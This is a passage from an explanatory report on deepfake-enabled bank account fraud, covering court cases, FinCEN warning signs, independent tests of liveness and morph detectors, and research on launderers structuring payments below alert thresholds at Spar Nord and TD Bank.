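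On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam district court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as prosecutors had requested. It also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), about twice the €6,240 prosecutors had sought. The award comes to roughly €280 per account. If it reflects the bank's own loss, the bank lost little, and most of the harm fell on the people the callers deceived.

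A second man may soon face trial. Police arrested a 38-year-old from Almere on 28 October 2026, and judges extended his detention by thirty days, according to *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*, a report by the regional broadcaster Omroep Flevoland. He is suspected of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money. The report doesn't name the bank, but a co-suspect was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which matches the ABN AMRO case. The arrest fits the first man's claim that somebody else was involved, but it doesn't show that the first man was unaware of the fraud.

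The same broadcaster reports that the bank went to the police in May 2025. If the bank had found all the accounts by then and they were all opened in 2025, the man had opened an average of at least nine a month.

### What American firms reported to FinCEN

In an alert to financial firms on 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) said that suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023, but gave no number. Some of the reports described criminals using generative AI to alter or create images for driving licences and passports. Criminals had combined these images with stolen personal details, or with invented ones to create synthetic identities.

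Some of the fraudulent applications succeeded. Criminals used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque, card, loan and unemployment-benefit fraud. They also used some as funnel accounts, which collect deposits made in many places so that others in the network can withdraw the money elsewhere.

Firms often discovered the fakes only when they looked at a customer's opening documents again. In some investigations, a reverse image search can show that an identity photo matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Other firms found the fakes after an account had behaved suspiciously. FinCEN's warning signs therefore cover the whole life of an account, and these are some of them:

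| When | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| At application | The photo shows signs of alteration, or doesn't fit the birth date |
| At application | Several identity documents contradict one another |
| During a live check | The customer reports repeated technical glitches or asks to switch to another channel |
| During a live check | The software detects a webcam plug-in that can play recorded video |
| After opening | Someone logs in from a location that doesn't fit the customer's profile |
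| After opening | Several similar accounts appear to act together |
| After opening | Money leaves as soon as it arrives, in ways that are hard to reverse |

FinCEN stresses that no single sign proves fraud. Honest customers also have bad connections and old photographs. But most of the signs can be checked without analysing pixels, and they don't become useless when deepfakes improve. The mismatch that exposed the ABN AMRO fraud was the same type as the first sign in the table.

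FinCEN also recommends live verification, in which the customer responds to prompts by audio or video. It concedes that criminals may be able to generate these responses, though the responses may contain inconsistencies. FinCEN's other recommendation is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This protects existing accounts better than new ones, because a fraudster who opens an account can register their own phone to receive the codes.

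FinCEN asked firms to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in their reports of suspected deepfake fraud. An annual count of these reports would measure the problem in the US better than a vendor's percentage, though it would miss deepfakes that firms didn't notice and could include some cases that weren't deepfakes.

### Cases in Hong Kong, Spain and Israel

In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people over a scheme that used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 bank account applications, about 30 of which succeeded, Brightside reports. The group merged a fraudster's face with the photo on each card, much as in Amsterdam. The success rate of about two in three comes from a single group and may overstate how often the method works, because groups whose first applications all failed may have given up before the police found them.

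A Spanish case involved live video, which should be harder to fool than a selfie. Police arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate a total of 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He targeted a company that issues digital certificates, rather than a bank. People in Spain and other EU countries use these certificates to prove their identity online and sign documents. The face-changing software failed briefly, and the camera showed his real face. A fraudulent certificate could be more useful than a fraudulent bank account because other organisations would accept it as proof of identity.

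In June 2026, Israeli police arrested a 20-year-old on suspicion of using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to impersonate dozens of people. According to Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using AI agents* (2026), the suspect allegedly opened bank accounts and obtained money and credit cards in their names. The accusation doesn't specifically concern altered faces, but if true, it suggests that AI can reduce the work of running many stolen identities as well as help fake images.

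### How common is it?

The largest growth figures come from companies that sell detection. Entrust, an identity verification company, reported in November 2026 that deepfake detections had risen 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24. Detections can rise because there are more attacks, but also because the software improves or the company gains customers. If Entrust's software had caught 30% of deepfakes in the first year and 60% in the second, a 165% rise (2.65 times as many detections) would mean that attempts rose by only about a third. A detected deepfake also probably failed, so the figure is weak evidence of how many accounts criminals opened.

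Brightside cites vendors' estimates that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, but advises treating such figures as signs of a trend rather than measurements. Brightside's business is staff training, so it has a reason to emphasise human error over technological failures.

Official figures don't count deepfake cases separately. Hong Kong police recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, slightly fewer than the 44,480 in 2024, with losses of HK$8.1 billion. The HKMA's slides list mule accounts, investment scams and deepfakes in remote onboarding as subjects of its work on fraud, but give no figure for deepfake cases. Even if each of the 30 or so accounts in the April 2025 case had received money from ten victims, that would be about 300 cases, or 0.7% of the 2025 total.

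Police record how a victim lost money but not how the criminal opened the account that received it, so deepfakes could have been used to open accounts in more of the 43,212 cases than that comparison suggests.

Court cases are an even smaller sample. According to a 2025–26 paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, 1.4 million people were victims of online fraud in 2024, while the criminal justice system can handle just under 7,000 cases of digital crime a year, or about one for every 200 victims. Some cases involve many victims, but most online fraud clearly never reaches a court.

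The known cases probably understate the problem. In Amsterdam and in Spain, a visible mistake gave the fraud away. If about one application in 47 contains such a mistake, as in the ABN AMRO case, a fraudster who made only ten applications would have about an 81% chance of avoiding them all. One case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but careful or small-scale fraudsters are still less likely to appear in police reports. The person whose document the fraudster used may also not know that the account exists. Brightside also cites reporting that sellers openly offer stolen biometric data and software for getting past identity checks, which suggests demand but not that the products work.

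One reason for caution about the deepfake threat is that criminals have simpler ways to get an account. They can pay or persuade a money mule to open one. Better deepfake detection would not help, because the mule's document is genuine and the mule really is the person on camera. Launderers who find a bank with checks as lax as TD Bank's also have little need for a deepfake.

In Amsterdam and Hong Kong, criminals needed real people's documents as well as an altered face. But selfie checks exist partly to stop people from using stolen documents, and deepfakes weaken that protection. A criminal with copies of many passports can then open many accounts without recruiting anyone. Deepfakes are therefore a greater threat to banks that accept a selfie and a photographed document as sufficient proof than to banks that also check the applicant's details against independent records or watch new accounts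 closely.

Deepfakes have been used to open dozens of accounts at a time, but so far there is no good evidence that a large share of the accounts launderers use were opened this way. Mules carry a risk that stolen documents don't, because the police can find and question a mule.

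## How well do face and document checks detect forgeries?

The known cases show that false faces and documents can get through remote onboarding, but not how often they do. To measure that, testers have to present a system with many fakes and many genuine users, then count the fakes it accepts and the genuine users it rejects.

### What the standards measure

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well systems detect presentation attacks, defines two error rates:

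- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom it rejects as attackers.

Suppose 6 of a laboratory's 300 mask attempts succeed and 40 of its 1,000 genuine attempts fail. The APCER is 6/300, or 2%, and the BPCER is 40/1,000, or 4%. As with alert thresholds, a stricter setting lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so a vendor's results are incomplete unless they include both rates.

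Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a tenth of the test attacks use masks and the rest use photographs, a system that stops every photograph but accepts 40% of masks has an average error rate of only 4%.

The standard covers how to test and report results but sets no pass mark. Vendors that advertise certification under it usually mean that an independent laboratory has attacked their product with a particular set of objects and confirmed the result. This doesn't show how the product would perform against other objects, or how a later version would perform. The standard also covers only what the camera films, so a product can do well under it without any defence against injection attacks.

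That gap matters more as liveness detection improves. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* cites Kévin Carta, who directs a testing laboratory and explains that good systems easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) fills part of the gap. This technical specification, known as CEN/TS 18099, explains how to plan a test of injection defences and requires testers to check that the system still accepts legitimate users. CEN, a European standards body, approved it provisionally for three years. The specification leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard, according to the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A bank that wants evidence on both kinds of attack therefore needs both tests.

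Laboratories grade injection attacks by the time and expertise they require. *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article by one such laboratory in Biometric Update, says a product passes if any part of the system stops the attack, whether or not that part was designed to. According to the same article, an ISO standard on injection is expected in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* is still a working draft, and its *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, on testing deepfake detectors, is also at an early stage. ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, already requires injection testing, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

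### Independent tests of liveness detection

The largest public test comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine people. The developers never saw the images. The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved against impersonation attempts, with the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine images.

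| Type of attack | Attack images | Attacks missed by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 0% |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% |

These figures overstate how well a single product would protect a bank, because no algorithm came first in every row. Only a small percentage of the 82 algorithms performed notably well. NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect, so the attacks readers can identify are mostly the ones that are easier to detect.

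Some algorithms also did worse at detecting people trying to hide their own identity. On this task, the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks. This matters to a bank that wants to recognise a customer it has already thrown out.

When the researchers added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. The test is three years old and covered only software that examines an existing image. It excluded injection, special sensors and systems that ask the user to move.

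In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested two of the things that NIST left out. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, in which the system asked them to make random gestures. In 72 of the sessions, software replaced the volunteer's face with another person's in real time and injected the result. The system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

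With so few sessions, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 10%. The researchers also excluded sessions in which the volunteer ran out of time. A system in real use would have rejected those, so the test probably understates how many honest users fail and overstates how many attacks succeed.

The gestures seemed to help. One detector's AUC rose from 0.88 while the volunteers held still to 0.99 while they moved. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The value of a gesture depended on the attacker's software, and the researchers advise verifiers to retest their gestures as that software changes.

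### Blended faces

NIST also tests software that detects morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in one photograph. Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine.

NIST reported in August 2025 that, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos, the best single-image detectors catch up to 100% of morphs made with software they were trained on, but well below 40% of those made with unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors catch 72% to 90% across different kinds of software. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* put one leading differential detector at roughly 72%. Mei Ngan of NIST suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases later.

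A false alarm rate of 1% may still be too high for a busy office. NIST's ongoing test, *FATE MORPH*, uses a stricter rate of 0.3% in its summary table.

Banks can't rely on ordinary face matching to catch morphs. Leading face recognition algorithms have become much better at recognising genuine people over the past seven years, but Ngan reported little if any improvement in their resistance to morphs.

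A differential detector should suit remote onboarding, because the bank already has two pictures to compare, the selfie and the document portrait. In the ABN AMRO case the selfies were blended, but many of the document portraits were genuine and could have served as the reference. Amada, Kakizaki and Miyagawa (2025) tried a related idea on video in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*. They measured how far the face in the video differed from a registered photo assumed to be genuine, and found that this significantly improved detection. To use this method, a bank would first have to know that the portrait on the document was authentic.

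### Deepfakes found in circulation

Researchers used to test deepfake detectors mainly on fakes they had made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to a checking service in 2024. The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers labelled each item real or fake by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and excluded those they couldn't settle.

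Freely available detectors had scored an AUC close to 1 on the older test sets. On the new material, their AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so on average these detectors did little better than chance. The best of them reached 0.63.

Commercial detectors did better, with the most accurate ones classifying 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images correctly. The audio figure may be too high because the researchers partly relied on commercial detectors to label doubtful clips. Users tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the set is harder than a random sample of online media.

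Several newer tests follow or extend this approach. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that carefully adapted general-purpose vision models could match the best commercial detectors on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. *VIGIL* (2026) has five levels of difficulty, the last with 42,000 images from social media and similar collections. Existing detectors fell further behind as the difficulty increased.

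*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult. Commercial services had the best median result, followed by general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, and then free detectors. Because 79 of the 100 images were fake, a program that labelled everything fake would be 79% accurate. Accuracy can also be misleading when fakes are rare. If one bank application in 1,000 is fake, a program that accepts everyone is 99.9% accurate.

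Deshmukh and colleagues also found that some detectors ranked images well but had badly chosen default thresholds. A bank that kept such a detector's default would get much worse results than you would expect from its AUC, so it should set the threshold using data from its own applicants.

People are not a dependable fallback, because they often miss good fakes when they judge by the face alone. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers, mostly technical students, to judge silent five-second clips of public speakers. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of those generated by seven recent video models. Bank staff have more to go on, such as the mismatched sex that exposed the ABN AMRO fraud.

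### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the real and fake examples in its training data. If the fakes are face swaps, it may learn to look for a faint seam where the new face meets the old head. A video generated from scratch has no such seam, so a detector that relies on this seam will miss it. The detector may even learn a difference that has nothing to do with forgery. If the fakes were saved in a different format from the real images, it can score well by recognising the format.

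Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older set of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on another set of face manipulations and from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new videos.

Retraining can help, but the benefit depends on the examples used. The researchers retrained the best detector three times, each time on fakes from a different generator, and tested each version on fakes from all seven generators. The detector's average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with the first generator, hardly changed with the second and fell to 0.72 with the third. A vendor therefore can't assume that retraining on the latest fakes will prepare its detector for the next ones.

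NIST found the same pattern earlier with morphs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique.

Differential detectors work better on forgeries made with new programs because they rely less on the traces a particular program leaves. As Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, they usually use face recognition to compare the identities in two pictures. A new program may leave different traces, but a blended face still differs from the genuine person's.

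Splitting data randomly into training and test sets hides much of the problem, because both sets then contain examples from every generator. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training on older generators and testing on newer ones. This is closer to a bank's situation, because the fakes it receives next year may come from software that doesn't exist yet.

### Forged documents

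The public evidence on document checks is thinner. Privacy rules keep researchers from publishing real identity documents, so most datasets use invented ones. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the largest dataset has more than 837,000 images across 20 types of document. But they are entirely synthetic and lack the flaws of real phone photographs. The only public dataset derived from real documents contains only small patches, so it can't be used to test whether a detector can spot a wrong layout. No dataset covers physical forgeries, digital edits and fully AI-generated documents together.

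For *FantasyID* (2025), Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues designed 13 styles of identity card for imaginary purposes and printed 362 cards with real people's faces. They photographed each card with two phones and scanned it with an office scanner, then made forgeries by swapping faces or changing text in the images.

In one test, four general-purpose forgery detectors rejected about half of the genuine cards at a threshold that should have let through 10% of forgeries. These detectors were not designed for identity documents. Commercial document checks may do far better, but public tests don't show by how much.

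### What repeated attempts do to an error rate

An error rate describes one attempt, and an attacker can make many. If a check accepts a share *p* of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a check accepts 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

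| Share of attacks accepted | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

A detector that makes a fifth as many errors reduces an attacker's chance of getting past the check at least once in 20 attempts from 64% to 18%. Keeping the old detector but allowing only three attempts reduces it to 14%. A limit is likely to cost less than a better detector, and it remains useful when a new generator appears.

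Genuine users need some retries. In the test by Firc and colleagues, allowing only one attempt would have shut out 11.1% of them. With three independent attempts, about 0.14% would fail every time, while an attacker's chance of passing would rise from 2.8% to about 8%. The real share of genuine users shut out would be higher, because someone with a poor camera is likely to fail repeatedly.

A limit on attempts works only if the bank can tell which ones come from the same attacker. An attacker with 20 stolen identities can make 20 first attempts, and one who tries 20 banks may make only one at each, so banks need to link applications and share data, as they would to catch synthetic identities. This matters more with injection, because European Association for Biometrics experts quoted by Biometric Update warn that an attacker who can inject images can repeat the process at volume, while holding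 a mask up to a camera takes manual work.

Limiting attempts helps much less when the check is weak. In the Hong Kong case, about 30 of 44 applications succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have a 68% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 97% chance of passing within three.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If someone submits the same file 20 times, the software will probably give the same answer each time, so the chance of success stays near 5%. But attackers also learn from their attempts. Suppose they use ten methods equally often, nine never work, and the tenth works half the time. The average acceptance rate is still 5%. Someone who tries each method twice has a 75% chance of getting in and learning which method works. After that, 20 attempts produce about ten accounts instead of one.

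This is another reason to measure error rates for each type of attack. It also makes a successful forgery more useful to the attacker than a failed one is to the bank, unless the bank finds the account, works out how the forger got in and checks for others.

### Replacing detection with digital signatures

A bank can avoid some of this guesswork by asking for data that a government has digitally signed. The issuer calculates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a forger changes one letter of the name or one pixel of the portrait, the check fails, no matter how realistic the change looks or which generator produced it.

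Passports with chips already work this way. The customer holds the passport against a phone, which reads the signed name, birth date and portrait. Many chips also contain a secret key that never leaves them, so the phone can detect a copied chip. A bank that required a chip reading would stop applicants who had only pictures of other people's documents, like those in the ABN AMRO case. The signed portrait would also be a reliable reference for a differential detector.

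But a thief may have the actual passport, so the bank still has to check that the applicant is its rightful holder. A signature also preserves any error made when the passport was issued. If the passport office accepts a morphed photograph, two people can use the resulting passport, which is genuine and has a valid signature. Ngan and Grother therefore advise authorities to take the photograph in a setting they trust wherever possible.

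Digital wallets store the holder's details on a phone, signed by the government and linked to a secret key on the device. When a bank asks for proof, it sends a new random number, and the phone signs it after the holder enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint. A recording of an earlier exchange is useless because the number changes each time.

| Credential | Coverage in late 2026 | Who may still get through |
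|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Most countries issue chip passports, but many people have no passport | A thief or lookalike with the real passport; two people sharing a morphed one |
| EU digital identity wallet | EU law requires each member state to offer one by the end of 2026, and banks to accept it about a year later | Someone who obtains a wallet in another person's name; a coerced or paid holder |
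| Mobile driving licence | Available in some US states and a few other countries | The same |

The EU wallet is too new to replace photographed documents at most banks. Citizens don't have to use it, and people from outside the EU will often need another way to prove their identity.

NIST revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025. They apply to US federal agencies, though private firms can follow them. According to iProov, which has a commercial interest in stricter rules, the new version requires detection of injection attacks at higher levels of assurance. The guidelines also provide for credentials held in digital wallets, which makes it easier to rely on digital signatures.

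Signing could also protect camera images. If the device signed each image as it was taken, the bank could reject any injected afterwards. Experts quoted by Biometric Update think this is technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon, partly because many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. Existing schemes that attach signed records of origin to media are voluntary, as Deshmukh and colleagues note, so a missing record is only weak evidence of forgery.

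### Stolen phones, coerced holders and account recovery

To use the wallet on a stolen phone, a thief needs the PIN or the holder's fingerprint. The thief may have learned the PIN by watching the owner type it. Once the owner notices the theft, they can report it and have the credential cancelled.

Signatures and better deepfake detection don't stop money mules, because mules use their own identities. Signatures also can't show that a holder is acting under threat or on a fraudster's instructions. Banks have to look for these cases in how the account is used.

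Account recovery brings back the problem the signature was supposed to solve. When people lose their phones, the issuer needs to give them a new credential. If it accepts a selfie and a photographed document, an attacker can claim to have lost a phone and face the same checks as before. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, names remote onboarding and account recovery as the two places where liveness detection is the only barrier to identity theft. The Spanish digital certificate case suggests that first-time issuing has the same weakness.

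Banks will also need a photo route for customers who have no wallet or chip passport, and attackers will choose it. This helps the bank by concentrating fraud in a smaller group. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, and 80% of honest applicants use signed credentials. The photo route then has about 20,000 honest applicants and all 100 fraudsters, so fraud is five times as common there as among all applicants. A check that wrongly rejects 11.1% of honest users would affect about 2,200 people instead of 11,100, few enough for staff to review every rejection. However, people without a recent passport or a suitable phone would face the strictest checks because fraudsters use the same route.

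## Do launderers know the alert thresholds, and do they adapt to them?

Identity checks don't stop money mules, so banks rely on transaction monitoring to catch them. Many monitoring rules trigger an alert when an amount reaches a threshold, and anyone who knows the threshold can stay below it.

### The public $10,000 threshold

The American threshold for reporting large cash transactions has always been public. Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report is routine and does not imply suspicion. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the government has not adjusted it for inflation. An adjustment would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal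 programmes for Congress.

Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer write in *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) that by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting larger sums to avoid the report. Several federal appeals courts did not regard this as a crime. Congress made it a crime on 26 October 1986, and the law took effect the following January. According to *Structuring*, an archived entry in a Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors had to prove defendants knew that splitting sums this way was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many cases, and people already convicted asked the courts to reopen theirs. Congress removed the requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to show only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

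Since 1987, the Treasury has required banks to add up all the cash transactions in a day that they know are by or for the same person. Launderers could respond by spreading deposits over several days, people or banks, but the legal definition of structuring now covers all three methods, whatever the amounts.

Whether splitting deposits is illegal depends on the depositor's purpose, but a bank mostly sees amounts. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told firms in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. Many honest businesses take in about that much cash, and others split their deposits although the money is legal. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the inspector general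 who oversees the US tax authority, found that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 structuring investigations where auditors could tell its source. The businesses involved included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations.

The 91% probably overstates how often structurers are honest. Investigators had an incentive to pick cases they could settle quickly, and cases against drug traffickers take longer than cases against restaurant owners. But the figure still shows that a run of deposits just under the limit is weak evidence of laundering.

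Avoiding a routine currency transaction report can also lead to a more serious suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, presumably including follow-ups. Of the suspicious activity reports, 1.25 million cited structuring. IRS criminal investigators traced 11.7% of their new cases to a report of some kind. Of those cases, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report. Given the number of each filed, an individual suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start a case as a currency transaction report.

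### Thresholds that only the bank knows

Banks also set their own alert thresholds and keep them confidential. Jensen and colleagues explain that American banks generally set theirs below $10,000 because they expect structuring around that public threshold.

Keeping alert thresholds secret makes structuring slower and riskier. Suppose a launderer has 100,000 kroner in cash and a bank reviews deposits of 20,000 or more. A launderer who knew the threshold could stay below it with six deposits, but one who didn't might deposit 5,000 at a time to be safe, which takes 20 deposits, or might guess too high and trigger an alert. Each extra deposit takes time and is another chance for a cashier to become suspicious or another rule to trigger an alert.

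A leaked threshold would remove that cost, and the bank might never find out. Jensen and colleagues therefore searched the bank's own data for signs of a leak.

### How the Spar Nord test works

Spar Nord is a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, large enough for regulators to treat it as important to the country's financial system. The researchers got the data through Jensen, who works there. They studied about 50,000 type A and 250,000 type B transactions from 2019, and each type had its own threshold. They don't disclose what the types are.

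Jensen and colleagues apply a method from tax research to payments. When a tax rate jumps at a certain income, some people report an income just below it, and economists estimate how many by comparing reported incomes with a smooth curve.

They start by converting every amount *t* to a logarithm measured from the threshold *T*:

z = ln(*t*) − ln(*T*)

On this logarithmic scale, the threshold is 0, a payment of half the threshold is −0.69 and a payment of twice the threshold is +0.69. Payment sizes at Spar Nord roughly follow a bell curve on this scale, whereas a few huge payments would stretch a histogram drawn on an ordinary scale. The researchers discard the smallest and largest 0.1% of payments and sort the rest into a histogram, with the edge of one bar exactly at the threshold. Data like the bank's produce fewer than 20 bars, and the top of each bar's range is about twice the bottom.

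Next they set aside the bars where structuring would show, which are one bar below the threshold and one to three bars above it. They fit a smooth curve (a polynomial) through the remaining bars to estimate how tall the missing bars would be if nobody adapted to the threshold. This estimate is called the counterfactual distribution.

Structuring should leave too many payments just below the threshold and too few above it, so the measure adds the two:

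structuring measure = (observed − expected, below) + (expected − observed, above)

If the curve predicts 10% of payments in the bar below the threshold and 6% in the bar above it, and the bank finds 10.4% and 5.8%, the measure is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points. It can be negative if there are fewer payments below the threshold than the curve predicts.

A small positive value could be due to chance, so the researchers recalculate the measure on 10,000 random samples, each drawn from the data with repeats allowed and the same size as the original. They count the result as a sign of structuring only if at least 95% of the recalculated values are above zero.

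### What the simulations detected

To see how much structuring the test would detect, Jensen and colleagues generated artificial payments resembling the bank's. They then removed some payments above the threshold and replaced each with several smaller ones below it. They ran two versions of the test for type A and three for type B, varying the number of bars above the threshold.

| Simulated data | Payments split up | Smaller payments added | Versions that detected it |
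|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 0.1% split | 49 | 106 | 0 of 2 |
| Type A, 0.5% split | 249 | 534 | 2 of 2 |
| Type B, 0.1% split | 249 | 554 | 2 of 3 |
| Type B, 0.5% split | 1,247 | 2,807 | 3 of 3 |

The paper concludes that structuring can be detected when it affects as little as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions. The absolute number also seems to matter. Splitting 249 payments was detected in both data sets, at least in most versions, but splitting 49 in a year was not. One careful launderer, or a small ring, could easily split few enough payments to avoid detection.

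The simulations also favored the method. The artificial payments followed a bell curve exactly, and the artificial launderers moved money only within the two bars above the threshold and the one below it. The version that missed 249 split payments searched three bars above the threshold, one more than the simulated structuring reached. With real launderers, nobody would know how many bars to search.

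### What the test found at Spar Nord

No version of the test detected structuring in the bank's real data. The narrowest version came closest, on type B, with a measure of 0.12% and a lower limit of −0.01%, just short of significance. The wider versions gave negative values.

For type A, the measure was −0.97% in the narrow version and −3.22% in the wide one. Structuring can't explain a negative value. The more likely reason is that the curve fits real payments less well than artificial ones, perhaps because people like round sums. If so, the test was less sensitive at Spar Nord than in the simulations. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of type A payments raised the wide measure by about 1.5 percentage points. At that rate, starting from −3.2%, the wide version would have detected structuring only if it involved more than 1% of payments.

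Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the mix of payment sizes changed after the bank retired the threshold for type A in 2020 or 2021, as it should have if launderers had been avoiding that threshold. They compared the last month before the change with the same month a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.26), nor was it with two months of data. Going back further did produce significant differences, but those months fell in Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, which the researchers think changed how people paid.

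This check adds little, because it could hardly have detected structuring on the scale of the simulations. If the bank still handled about 4,200 type A payments a month, as in 2019, a gap would have had to be about three percentage points to be statistically significant, but splitting 0.5% of payments moves the share below the threshold by only about half a point. The check also depends on launderers having learned that the threshold was gone, since any who kept avoiding it would not have changed the distribution.

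The method relies on two assumptions, and the paper states that it tests neither. The first is that launderers don't split the very largest payments. Compliance officers at the bank thought this was right for the two types studied, though launderers do sometimes move large sums, for example to buy property. The second is that launderers who know a threshold stay just below it. The test would miss a cautious launderer who knew the threshold but stayed far below it. Staying just below it also helps launderers less at Spar Nord than in the simple model, because the bank's other rules can flag smaller payments.

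The null result makes it unlikely that many Spar Nord customers were keeping payments of these two kinds just under the thresholds in 2019. It is much weaker evidence that the thresholds were secret, because the result would be the same if they had leaked but few people used them, or if launderers preferred another bank or another kind of payment. Published tests of this kind will probably lean towards finding nothing, because a bank that found a leak would have good reasons not to publish it.

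A useful next step would be to test the method on American cash deposits around $10,000. That reporting threshold is widely known, so if the method found no structuring there, it would be poor at detecting leaked thresholds elsewhere.

### What insiders sell

Banks worry about leaks because employees have helped launderers before. Jensen and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs banker convicted over money looted from a Malaysian state fund, a Wells Fargo banker who pleaded guilty to laundering charges, and staff at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. But they cite no case in which an insider passed on an alert threshold.

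The TD Bank insiders sold launderers help that was more useful than knowing the alert thresholds. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2024, five branch employees opened accounts for people who were moving drug money or other suspect funds to Colombia, typically for bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. They often did so without the account holder present, and one opened an account while the branch was closed. They also replaced blocked debit cards and helped open new accounts when the bank shut old ones. More than $39 million left the accounts through 194,940 cash machine withdrawals, which averaged about $200.

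The insiders were careless. Some took bribes by electronic transfer into their own accounts at TD, and one used the launderers' cards at the cash machine in the branch where the insider worked. The bank did not identify any of them until the police arrested one in October 2023.

### What TD Bank left unmonitored

Launderers at TD had little need for leaked thresholds, because the bank didn't check most payments against a threshold rule. Between 2018 and 2024, TD left 14.6 billion transactions out of automated monitoring, which was 92% of all its transactions and 74% of their total value. The payments it did monitor were about four times as large on average, so it covered some of the bigger sums.

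| What TD did not monitor properly | For how long |
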